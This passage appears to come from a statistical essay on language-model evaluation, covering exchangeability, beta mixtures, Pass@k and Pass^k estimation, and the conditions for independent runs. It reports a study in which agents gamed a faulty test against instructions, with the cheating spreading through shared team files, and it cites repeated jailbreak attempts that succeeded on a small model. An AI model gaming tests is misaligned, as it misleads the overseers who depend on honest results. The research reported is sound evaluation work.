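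After five passes on one question, the forecast for a sixth run on it is 0.90, but the forecast for a first run on another randomly picked question is still 0.5, because each question has its own θ. In practice, evaluators have to estimate the mixing distribution, so results on many questions do shift the forecast for a new one by changing the estimated base rate. Five passes on one question are much weaker evidence about that base rate than passes on five different questions.

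### Beta distributions and Laplace's rule

Real benchmarks contain more than two success rates. The variation in θ is commonly modeled with a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1) for two positive numbers a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and it gives ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). Large values of a and b concentrate θ around the mean, while values below 1 make the density highest near 0 and 1.

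With a beta distribution, the forecast after s passes in n runs is very simple:

(a + s) / (a + b + n).

It is as if the evaluator had already seen a + b runs on the question, a of them passes. Setting a = b = 1 makes θ uniform from 0 to 1 and gives Laplace's rule of succession, (s + 1)/(n + 2). The forecast is 2/3 after one pass and 6/7 after five out of five. Laplace's rule is the right forecast if the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. On the made-up benchmark, its forecast after one pass would be too low, at 0.67 instead of 0.82.

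A beta distribution with a = b = 0.281 has the same base rate and ρ as the made-up benchmark. Their first three moments also match, so they give identical forecasts after one or two runs, and no one could tell them apart from three runs per question, even with a million questions. Their forecasts differ after longer streaks. After three passes, the beta forecast is 0.921, against 0.899 for the made-up benchmark, and after five it is 0.949 against 0.900.

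### When success breeds success

The forecast rises after a pass because the pass is evidence about a success rate that was already fixed. A forecast could also rise because the pass itself makes later passes more likely, as in the Pólya urn from the previous section, where each draw adds a ball of the colour drawn. *A Polya Contagion Model for Networks* (2017) follows the usual interpretation of the urn, treating each draw as a step in a contagion in which every red ball drawn makes further red balls more likely.

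An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each ball drawn goes back with another of the same color, and red counts as a pass. The probability of pass, pass, fail is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, and the probability of pass, fail, pass is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4. Both equal 1/12. Changing the order of the results only reorders the numerators, so the draws are exchangeable. As noted earlier, a coin with θ uniform from 0 to 1 gives the same probabilities. After s red balls in n draws, the probability that the next ball is red is the urn's current share of red balls, (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule.

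More generally, an urn that starts with R red and B black balls and gains Δ balls per draw matches a beta distribution with a = R/Δ and b = B/Δ. *Initialization and Curing Policies for Polya Contagion Networks* (2020) gives this as the distribution of the limiting share of red balls. The correlation between two draws is Δ/(R + B + Δ). If Δ is −1, we remove each ball we draw, and for ten balls the formula gives −1/9, the correlation when drawing without replacement.

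A process with a fixed hidden success rate and one in which each success makes the next more likely can both give any particular sequence of results the same probability. No statistical test can then tell them apart from a single sequence, however long, but restarting the process or interfering with it can. If we return the urn to one ball of each colour and draw another thousand times, the share of red balls will settle at a new value, whereas a coin's share of heads will return to its old one. Adding red balls to the urn partway through changes later draws, but writing extra heads in the notebook has no effect on a coin.

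When a language model answers separate requests and keeps no memory between them, one success can't cause another, so a fixed success rate is the right description. An agent that saves its successful solutions and reuses them is more like the urn, because one success can lead to others. Its log of passes and fails might look exactly like that of an agent with no memory and a fixed success rate, so an evaluator would have to wipe its memory and run the trials again to tell which kind it is.

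### Passing once and passing every time

Evaluators often summarise repeated runs with two probabilities. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs on a question passes, which matters to a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works. Pass^k is the probability that all k pass, which matters to a company that lets an agent handle refunds unattended. Runs are independent given θ, so over the whole population of questions

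Pass^k = E[θ^k] and Pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − θ)^k].

In the made-up benchmark, Pass^5 is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.1⁵, or 0.295. Multiplying the successive forecasts, 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.890 × 0.899 × 0.900, gives the same answer. An evaluator who treated the runs as independent, each with the base rate of 0.5, would get 0.5⁵, or 0.031.

| k | Pass^k | Pass^k from the base rate | Pass@k | Pass@k from the base rate |
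|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.410 | 0.250 | 0.590 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.031 | 0.705 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.001 | 0.826 | 0.999 |

Unless every question has the same θ, calculating from the base rate always makes a model look less consistent than it is and retries look more useful than they are. This happens because the curve θ^k bends upwards for k above 1, so its average over different values of θ is greater than its value at the average θ.

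### Estimating the two from a few runs

Evaluators don't observe θ, and using each question's observed pass rate in its place gives biased estimates of Pass^5 and Pass@5, even though the observed rate itself is unbiased. Suppose a question has θ = 0.9 and the observed rate is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1. The average of 0.8⁵ and 1⁵ is 0.66, which is higher than the true value, 0.9⁵ = 0.59, because overestimating the rate raises its fifth power more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. With five runs on each question of the made-up benchmark, this plug-in method would on average give 0.353 for Pass^5 instead of 0.295, and 0.647 for Pass@5 instead of 0.705.

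The bias can be very large for larger k. The true Pass^60 of the made-up benchmark is 0.0009, because even a question with θ = 0.9 will almost certainly fail at least once in 60 runs. But with five runs per question, about 30% of questions will pass all five, and the plug-in method treats each of these as certain to pass every run, so its estimate of Pass^60 will be about 0.295.

An evaluator who has made at least k runs on each question can instead estimate Pass^k without bias. For each question, the evaluator finds the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run passed, then averages these shares over questions. With four passes in five runs and k = 2, six of the ten pairs consist of two passes, so the question's estimate is 0.6, whereas the plug-in estimate is 0.8², or 0.64. For Pass@k, the evaluator counts the sets with at least one pass.

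This method can't estimate Pass^60 from only five runs per question. As the previous section showed, the results of five runs depend on the mixing distribution only through its first five moments, and Pass^60 is the sixtieth moment. To estimate it, an evaluator has to assume something about the distribution's shape, and the estimate can depend heavily on that assumption. The beta distribution with a = b = 0.281 has a Pass^60 of 0.156, more than a hundred times that of the made-up benchmark, although three runs per question couldn't distinguish them.

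In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) tested how well such an assumption works on real data. They used the number of passes on each question to fit either one beta distribution or a mixture of up to four, then calculated Pass@k and Pass^k from the fitted distribution. Their data covered 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 runs on every question. They gave each method only some of the runs and compared its estimates with the unbiased estimates from all 80. The table shows the average error in percentage points for k = 60 when each method had five runs per question.

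| Benchmarks | Questions in each | Pass@60, plug-in | Pass@60, beta fit | Pass^60, plug-in | Pass^60, beta fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 80 groups | 30 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 17.0 | 5.8 |
| Further competition mathematics, 20 groups | 30–53 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 23.4 | 9.9 |
| Graduate-level questions, 4 groups | 3,600 | 17.9 | 1.6 | 14.5 | 1.8 |

The beta fit did much better everywhere, and the selection rule chose a single beta distribution in 95% of all fits. The errors were smallest on the benchmark with 3,600 questions. Tironi and colleagues caution that models and difficulty also differed there, but more questions should help, because the method has to estimate the shape of a distribution over questions. On the smaller benchmarks, the average error for Pass^60 was 6 to 10 points, which is large enough to change the order of two similar models.

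Once the number of runs reached k, the unbiased direct estimator had a lower average error than the beta fit for both metrics on all three collections. For Pass^k on the first collection, its error was 1.0 points, against 1.9 for the beta fit. The comparison somewhat favours the direct estimator, because the reference values came from the same estimator and included the same runs. Even so, there is little reason to assume a beta distribution when the metric can be estimated without it, and Tironi and colleagues recommend direct estimation in this case.

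They also calculated 95% intervals from the beta fits for 20 models on a 30-problem mathematics competition, again using five runs per problem. All 60 intervals contained the reference value, but they were 25 to 30 points wide on average because they allow for the choice of problems as well as the randomness of the runs. The reference value covered only those 30 problems, so intervals built for the wider population of problems should contain it more than 95% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often the intervals would contain the population value.

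Knowing something about each question in advance reduces the spread in θ but may not remove it. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) predicted a model's chance of solving a competition mathematics problem from its text. When they calculated Pass@k, they still used a beta distribution to adjust the average prediction for the remaining variation in success rates. This brought their predictions closer to the observed results for up to ten attempts.

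### Hard questions and power laws

On a single question, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − θ)^k, which shrinks exponentially with k. Researchers who averaged over whole benchmarks found much slower progress. The negative logarithm of Pass@k, which is close to the unsolved share when that share is small, fell roughly as a power of k. Under a power law, each halving of the unsolved share requires multiplying the number of attempts by the same factor, so each halving takes more additional attempts than the last.

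*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the questions with θ close to zero. After k attempts, a model has probably solved the questions whose success rate is well above 1/k, but not those whose rate is well below it. The unsolved share therefore depends on how many questions have rates below about 1/k. If θ is uniform from 0 to 1, that share is exactly 1/(k + 1), so doubling the attempts roughly halves it. For a beta distribution, the share falls in proportion to k^(−a). With a = 0.281, halving it takes about 12 times as many attempts.

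They prove that this holds for mixing distributions in general. If the density of θ near zero is proportional to θ^(c − 1) for some positive c, then the negative logarithm of Pass@k falls in proportion to k^(−c) for large k. Conversely, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent c requires a density of that form. The made-up benchmark has no questions with θ below 0.1, so its results don't follow a power law. After 100 attempts, about 1 in 75,000 of its questions would remain unsolved, compared with 13.5% under the beta distribution that matches its first three moments.

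To check the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed attempts by Pythia language models at 128 mathematics problems, and attempts to make several other models comply with 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially with repeated attempts, even where the average failure rate followed a power law. The exception to the power law was Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Repeated attacks on it succeeded for every harmful request within the sampling budget, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law, as the theory predicts when no request has a success rate near zero.

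A power law can't continue forever on a finite benchmark, though. Eventually the hardest solvable question accounts for nearly all the remaining decline, which becomes exponential again. If some questions have θ = 0, Pass@k levels off below 1. An evaluator who has seen a thousand failures on a question can't tell whether its success rate is zero or one in a million, but a million more attempts would probably produce a success in the second case and never in the first.

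Pass^k similarly depends on the other end of the scale. Tironi and colleagues show that when θ follows a beta distribution, pass^k falls in proportion to k^(−b), so long-run consistency depends on how many questions have θ close to 1.

### Consistency on easy questions

In November 2026, Google researchers tested the consistency of 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model answers each question four times and gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of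 questions correctly on a single try, but received credit for only 85.8% of families on average.

Sixteen independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, would all be right only 61% of the time. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try. If its answers were independent, it would have received credit for 70% of families, but it received credit for 92.4%. Its errors were concentrated in a few families, as we would expect if success rates differ between questions.

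In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) makes a common argument about agents, that a model with a 96% to 98% success rate can fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. At 97% per step, a model is more likely than not to fail a task with 23 independent steps. This calculation is reasonable if every step is like a fresh question, but it overstates the danger if the steps repeat one task, because a model that has done the task correctly 22 times will probably do it correctly again.

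The results also don't represent easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues dropped any original question that all five earlier models got right in all four attempts, so both the single-try scores and the consistency scores would probably be higher on an ordinary sample of easy questions.

The gap between 97% and 86% combines the effects of repeating a question and of changing it. Either effect alone could explain GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores. The model might always fail about 12 of the 544 questions, spread over 10 families, and always pass the rest, so repeating a question would make no difference. Or it might pass each of the four questions 71% of the time in about one family in 13 and never fail elsewhere, so switching to a variant would make no difference.

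All of the top five also solved every family at least once. If solving a family required correct answers to all four questions, then each of the five got every question right at least once, and the first explanation is wrong. If it took only one correct answer, both explanations remain possible.

Repetition must account for some of the gap for at least one model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon missed credit for 19.5% of families, according to Faisal. It was among the top five, so it failed at most about 4% of questions on a single try. If it failed the same questions every time, those failures could affect at most about 16% of families, or 18% allowing for rounding. So it must have answered some questions correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. An evaluator could measure the effects of repetition and variants separately by calculating Pass^4 for individual questions. The drop from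 the single-try score to Pass^4 is due to repetition, and the further drop to the family score is due to the variants.

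## What must be held fixed for runs to be independent

The formulas for Pass@k and Pass^k multiply probabilities for separate runs on one question, which is correct only if the runs are independent once θ is fixed. For a language model, we can argue for this from the way the software produces each run. Let s stand for everything that determines a run apart from chance, including the weights, the prompt, the sampling settings, the tools and the scoring rule. Let U_r stand for the random numbers that the software uses in run r. The result of the run is then a function of the two:

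Y_r = g(s, U_r).

The hidden success rate θ is the probability that g(s, U_r) equals 1. If s is the same on every run and the random numbers in different runs are independent, the results are independent, because functions of independent quantities are independent. Every run also has the same success rate θ.

This argument assumes that the set-up stays the same, each run uses fresh random numbers, no run affects another, and the scorer marks each run separately. An evaluator who reaches a model through a company's servers controls only some of these conditions. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, lists hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variability alongside sampling.

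### Caches, updates and outages

Suppose the provider stores answers and, with probability c, returns the stored answer to a repeated question instead of generating a new one. The correlation between a run and its repeat, given θ, is then c. If c is 1, five runs all record the same answer. Evaluators can check for stored answers by comparing the texts, since a model at an ordinary temperature will almost never write the same long program twice. Some providers store only the model's processing of the prompt, which doesn't affect independence because the model still samples a new answer.

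A silent update to the model changes θ partway through the runs. Suppose a question's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5 after two of four runs. The results are still independent, but they are no longer identically distributed. The variance of the number of passes is 0.68, while the binomial formula with the average rate of 0.7 gives 0.84, so a confidence interval based on the formula would be slightly too wide. The bigger problem is that 0.7 isn't the success rate of either version of the model.

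Gradual drift in the service can do more damage, because it affects many questions at once. If a provider shortens the model's reasoning when its servers are busy, an evaluator who tests on a busy afternoon will get lower scores across the whole benchmark. Results on different questions then rise and fall together, so testing more questions that afternoon doesn't average the effect away.

Numerical effects are harder to see. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round at every step, a different order can change the last few digits of the result. Occasionally this changes which token the software picks, and then the rest of the answer changes too. If the other requests in the batch vary haphazardly, the effect adds fresh randomness to each run. But if all of an evaluator's runs use the same hardware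 in the same configuration, they share its numerical effects. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which differences in infrastructure moved results by up to nine percentage points, even at temperature zero.

Outages produce clusters of failures. In the LeetCode experiment, Zhou and colleagues sent 16,000 requests and five came back empty. All five were GPT-4.1's runs on a single problem under a single prompt. If requests had failed independently, the chance of this would be less than one in a trillion. Zhou and colleagues dropped the problem for every model. If they had scored the missing answers as fails, one technical fault would have counted as five failures by the model.

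Retries usually change the success rate without making the runs dependent. If the software reruns every failed attempt once and keeps the better result, a question with θ = 0.5 will have a recorded success rate of 0.75. Rerunning only after technical errors can also make the model look better than it is, because hard questions tend to need longer answers, which are more likely to time out and be discarded.

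Agents that run programs or edit files need a clean environment for each run. If one run leaves a working solution in a shared folder, the agent may find it in the next. The scoring environment can also matter. On LeetCode, 7.3% of the analysed runs exceeded the time limit and 0.9% exceeded the memory limit, and Zhou and colleagues note that these verdicts can differ between submissions of identical code. If the judge's server slows down briefly, several correct programs could fail together.

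Separate scoring matters most when the judge is another language model. If the judge sees five answers together and passes only the best one, a pass for one answer guarantees a fail for the other four. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 95 real security flaws, used a judge that didn't know which model or which pass through the benchmark had produced a finding. This keeps the other results from influencing the verdict. The judge may still misread a particular flaw the same way every time, but that error becomes part of θ and leaves the runs independent given θ.

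### Agents that see one another's work

Runs can strongly influence one another even when the weights and instructions never change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and agents could pass it only by writing code aimed at the test itself, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna alone, 7% cheated this way.

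Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

Suppose that a team's file contains an accepted cheat with probability 0.07, and that its members then cheat at the rates Vaid found. Each member cheats with probability 0.103. Two members both cheat with probability 0.063, about six times the product of their separate probabilities, and the correlation between them is 0.57. The file plays the same role as the secretly chosen coin. Given its contents, the two agents may well be independent, so an evaluator could treat them as separate trials when estimating how often agents cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. But to estimate how often agents in teams cheat overall, the evaluator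 has to treat each team as one trial.

A single example was enough to change behaviour in three of the models:

| Model | No accepted cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Not every model responded this way. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Evaluators therefore need to measure the size of the dependence for each model.

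The influence also carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then started a second problem with an empty file in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%. Starting a new conversation for every run would remove most of this effect, though perhaps not all if notes pass from one run to the next.

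In a larger experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the recent code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, against 2% for the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, so results from early and late rounds were not exchangeable. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The agents' results were not independent, because cheating spread between neighbours, but how far it spread varied with the problem.

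### Temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable next token, so apart from numerical effects every run gives the same answer and θ is either 0 or 1 on every question. The runs are still independent given θ, but only trivially, because constants are always independent. The first run is enough to determine θ, so the other four add no information about it.

Reusing one seed at a higher temperature also produces identical runs, but only because the evaluator has made one draw and copied it. The question may have θ = 0.6, yet the runs will all succeed or all fail. At temperature zero, a single run gives the true success rate for that temperature.

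Lowering the temperature can increase the variance between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce. Miller gives the example of true/false questions that the model answers with one token. Suppose that at temperature 1, the model's probability θ of passing a question is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the randomness of individual runs adds another 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always passes the questions on which θ was above 0.5 and always fails the rest. This removes the randomness within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4.

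With one run per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature, so 100 questions give a standard error of 5 points for accuracy on the wider population of questions. Repeated runs at temperature 1 can reduce the standard error towards 2.9 points, but any number of repeated runs at temperature zero leaves it at 5 points.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score. In Miller's other example, θ is uniform between 1/3 and 1 at temperature 1, which gives an average of 2/3. At temperature zero, the average rises to 3/4, and the variance between questions rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature unless the aim is to study the model at the lower setting. Messing adds that when a model reasons at length at temperature zero, it follows a single path in which early word choices compound, and this path may not be typical of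 the model's answers.

Temperature zero is still useful if a company will run the model at that setting and cares only about the questions in the benchmark. One run on each question then gives the exact score, provided the hardware reproduces it. If repeated runs differ, the differences mostly reflect the provider's infrastructure. The correlation between runs also depends on temperature, so the high values from the LeetCode experiment, which mostly used temperature 0.3, shouldn't be carried over to an evaluation at temperature 1.

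### Conditions with only one draw

Keeping the set-up fixed makes the runs independent, but it also limits what we can learn from them. Every run on a typical benchmark uses the same prompt template, judge and scaffold (the software that gives an agent its tools and manages its steps). Every run also uses weights from one training run, and training the same design again from different random starting weights would produce a somewhat different model.

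If c stands for these shared conditions, the success rate on question q is θ(q, c), and the average over questions is μ(c). An evaluator can estimate μ(c) as precisely as the budget allows without learning how much μ changes from one c to another. Running a hundred questions under one prompt template samples question difficulty a hundred times but the template only once. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from different answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The shared conditions are a further source of variation, which an evaluation with only one template, scaffold and judge can't measure.

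Whether this matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that a particular released model scores 62% with a particular prompt, c is fixed and there is nothing further to average over. But someone who says that the model "can solve 62% of problems like these" probably means something that shouldn't depend on how the instructions are worded.

The wording can matter a lot. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading an extra sentence that said code passing the visible tests is accepted. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they had an empty team file and no such sentence. An evaluator who ran just one version a thousand times could have obtained a narrow interval around 44% with the first or 6% with the second.

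For agents, the scaffold and the information it supplies can matter as much as the model. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested 432 configurations on each of four scientific tasks, varying the information, reasoning, checking instructions, time limit and size of model. The information given to the agent mattered more than the size of the model. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration, so nearly half of the variance could not be observed by rerunning one configuration.

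The 54% is specific to this study, though. Wiedmann and colleagues deliberately chose contrasting settings, such as no guidance and a full recipe, and two sensible evaluators would usually differ by less. The study's scores also exclude runs that didn't finish in time.

Testing many models doesn't remove the effect of conditions they all share. Simecek and colleagues tested ten models on HoF-Bench with one scaffold, one family of prompts and one judge, and describe the results as covering ten configurations of a single analyser. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab similarly notes that if the scaffold contributes to the variance, estimates of a model's ability partly reflect the scaffold.

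### Why one set-up cannot reveal the mixture

We might hope to discover a hidden shared condition by running the model often enough and testing whether the results are independent. De Finetti's theorem shows that this can't work. Suppose that a statistical test declares a sequence "not independent" whenever the sequence belongs to some set E. Suppose also that the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time on independent trials, whatever their success rate t. Writing P_t for the probability under independent trials at rate t, this means that P_t(E) ≤ 0.05 for every t. If the sequence is exchangeable instead, the probability of an alarm is

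P(E) = ∫ P_t(E) dF(t) ≤ 0.05,

because an average of numbers that are all at most 0.05 can't be more than 0.05. The test therefore detects an exchangeable mixture no more often than it is allowed to raise false alarms, however long the sequence is. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, record this result for tests that can stop at any time, and call it "futile" to test independent trials against exchangeable ones.

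A single sequence from a mixture of coins looks exactly like tosses of one ordinary coin, because one coin is picked and used for every toss. Someone has to pick a coin again to find out that the bias could have been different. For an evaluator, picking again means writing a new prompt, using another judge or building another scaffold.

There is a small exception for sequences that can't continue forever. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) shows that an event that is improbable for independent pass/fail trials at every success rate can be up to 1.5√N times as probable for some exchangeable sequence of length N. For example, drawing all the balls from an urn with 50 black and 50 white always gives exactly 50 black, while 100 independent draws give exactly 50 at most 8% of the time. The exception doesn't apply to a language model, because an evaluator can always run it again.

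Tests can, however, detect effects that depend on the order of the runs. Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, take the results two at a time and keep only the pairs with one pass and one fail. If the runs are exchangeable, pass-then-fail and fail-then-pass are equally likely, whatever happened earlier, so a gambler who bets on the order can't expect to make money and has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty. Reaching twenty dollars is therefore good evidence against exchangeability.

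The coin described earlier repeats its last result with probability 0.9. In a mixed pair, the first toss matches the toss before the pair nine times out of ten, so a gambler who knows this will win most of the bets. But only a tenth of pairs are mixed, so the gambler's money would take about 160 tosses to grow twentyfold. Five runs on one question are far too few to detect this kind of memory, so evaluators need to combine evidence across questions.

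An evaluator can check for drift by comparing the first and last runs on each question. In the made-up benchmark, without drift, about 18 of the 100 questions should differ between the two runs, with improvements and declines equally likely. If 15 had gone from fail to pass and only 3 from pass to fail, the evaluator should suspect that something changed. This check requires knowing when each run took place. Zhou and colleagues didn't know this, so they couldn't check for drift.

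Vovk shows that the order of data can give strong evidence against exchangeability, using a standard set of 9,298 handwritten digits. His measure of evidence starts at 1 and is unlikely to become large if the data are exchangeable. It reached about 5 × 10¹⁸ on the digits in their original order, but ended at 0.014 after they were shuffled. Related methods can detect a change soon after it happens, so an evaluator could use them to look for a silent update during a long series of runs.

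No test catches every kind of order effect. As Ramdas and colleagues point out, if only the first coin in a sequence has a different bias, no one can reliably detect it from that sequence. On a benchmark, we could detect a problem that affects only the first run on each question by comparing first runs with later runs over many questions. This comparison can't detect a condition that stays the same for every run on every question, because there are no runs without it.

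### Coverage that gets worse with more data

An interval that ignores a shared condition can have almost the right coverage on a small benchmark and very poor coverage on a large one. Suppose an evaluator picks one prompt from many reasonable wordings, and the model's average score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points. The evaluator runs each question once, gets a score near 50%, and wants to estimate the average over both questions and wordings.

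| Questions | Reported standard error (points) | Standard error including the prompt (points) | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 37% |

Adding questions narrows the interval, but only adding wordings can bring its centre closer to the average over wordings. Messing finds the same pattern in simulations based on estimated variation from prompts, judges and temperature.

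Messing also measured these sources of variation on real tasks. In the safety experiment, three language models judged whether each of 141 answers was safe. Each model judged every answer eight times under each combination of five prompt wordings and three temperatures, for 50,760 judgements in all. Disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for 43.9% of the variance, while prompt wording accounted for about 4%. Ordinary intervals had 80% coverage, compared with 93% for intervals that included the additional sources. On a task that rated political ideology, coverage was 49% for the ordinary intervals and again 93% for the others.

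The repeats judged the same fixed answers again, so they don't show how much the answering models vary from run to run. The 43.9% also depends on the scale of measurement and rises to 87% in a log-odds model, partly because 94% of the answers were safe. The effect of prompts may be larger than it appears in the study, because a language model wrote the alternative wordings as close paraphrases.

The results on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, are less worrying for claims about a single model. Messing reports that the ordinary standard error was 57% too small, but this comparison includes variation from the choice of model as well as the prompt. The ordinary intervals contained each model's own average 93% of the time, because the prompts had little effect on two of the three models.

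I think whether to treat prompts as random draws depends on the claim being made, which is why the claim has to come first. A company that has settled on one prompt has no reason to care about other wordings. But an evaluator who tries one wording and then describes the result as the model's ability is generalising over wordings, even though nobody has a list of all the reasonable ones. Trying even a handful of alternatives would show whether the wording matters much. Averaging over judges has a further limit, which Messing acknowledges, in that the average will keep any bias all the judges share.

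### Comparing whole-benchmark scores

Some shared influences change from one pass through the benchmark to the next, and these can be detected in the scores. Suppose an evaluator runs every question once, records the score, and repeats this several times with the same questions. Each pass is called a sweep. If the only hidden differences are between questions, the variance of a sweep's score is the average of θ(1 − θ) divided by the number of questions, where θ is the model's probability of answering a given question correctly.

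For the made-up benchmark, the variance of a sweep's score is 0.09/100, so the standard deviation should be 3 points. The binomial formula with the base rate of 0.5 gives 5 points because it also includes the variance of θ. Repeated sweeps should therefore vary less than the binomial formula predicts whenever questions differ in difficulty. If they vary more than the average of θ(1 − θ) implies, the runs within a sweep probably share something, such as a busy server or a changed version of the model.

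The evaluator can make the comparison without knowing θ. If R runs on a question are independent given θ and have an observed pass rate p̂, then p̂(1 − p̂) × R/(R − 1) is an unbiased estimate of θ(1 − θ). The evaluator averages this estimate over questions, divides by the number of questions and takes the square root to get the expected spread between sweeps.

Suppose five sweeps score 50, 46, 55, 43 and 56, which gives a standard deviation of 5.6 points. If the expected standard deviation were the binomial figure of 5, as for independent tosses of a fair coin, at least this much spread would occur 28% of the time. With the correct figure of 3, it would occur less than 1% of the time. A shared disturbance with a standard deviation of 4 points would raise the total from 3 to almost exactly 5, so sweep scores that match the binomial formula can be a sign of such a disturbance.

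Five sweeps give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the true standard deviation is 3 points, the estimate will fall between about 1 and 5 points 95% of the time. With 20 sweeps, the range narrows to between 2.1 and 3.9. The method also requires the runs in a sweep to take place close together in time. If the provider processes all the runs in an unknown order, grouping them by run number will hide any temporary disturbance. A fixed prompt affects every sweep equally, so the evaluator has to change the prompt between sweeps to see its effect.

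In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 workshop paper, Buran and Čadek find that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially for agents. This excess variation is called overdispersion. They studied AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Allowing for overdispersion left the ranking of agents almost unchanged, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but substantially increased the uncertainty.

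To see which kind of variation this is, we need to look at what they compare the results with. They start from a Rasch model, which predicts the chance of success from an agent's overall ability and a task's overall difficulty. They then add a parameter, κ, for variation that this prediction doesn't explain. Both of them are also among the developers of HoF-Bench, and Simecek and colleagues write out a model of the same kind. There, each combination of model and task has its own hidden success rate, which follows a beta distribution centred on the Rasch prediction. A small κ means that these rates lie far from the prediction, so runs in the same combination agree more often than the prediction alone would imply. (The HoF-Bench paper at one point describes a small κ as meaning that they agree less, which is the wrong way round for its own formula.)

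So κ mainly measures how badly ability and difficulty predict each hidden success rate, not how much whole-benchmark scores vary between sweeps. If a Rasch model predicted 0.5 for every question on the made-up benchmark, the number of passes in four runs would have a variance of 2.92, almost three times the binomial value of 1. Yet the sweep scores would have a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 5.

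On HoF-Bench, allowing for overdispersion greatly improved the fit. We would expect this if some models are unusually good or bad at finding particular flaws, even if their runs are independent given θ. It could also happen if the runs for each combination of model and flaw shared some temporary condition. One batch of four runs per combination can't distinguish these explanations, but a second batch on another day could, because a lasting difference in θ would appear again and a temporary condition might not.

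## Pooling runs over a benchmark: which accuracy the interval is about

Suppose the model passes 250 of its 500 runs on the made-up benchmark, scoring 50%. If the evaluator repeated all the runs on the same 100 questions, the score would change a little, because individual runs are random. If the evaluator also drew 100 new questions from the same population, the score would change more, since the new set might contain 55 easy questions instead of 50. The first experiment is about benchmark accuracy and the second is about generalized accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind NIST's summary, distinguishes these two measures.

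### Two variances for one score

Benchmark accuracy is the average of the hidden success rates of the N questions, which we can write as θ̄. The score's error as an estimate of the base rate μ then has two parts:

score − μ = (score − θ̄) + (θ̄ − μ).

The first part comes from the randomness of the runs. One run on a question with success rate θ has variance θ(1 − θ), so the average of R independent runs has variance θ(1 − θ)/R. Averaging over N questions divides the variance by N again. The variance of the score around benchmark accuracy is therefore

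E[θ(1 − θ)] / (NR).

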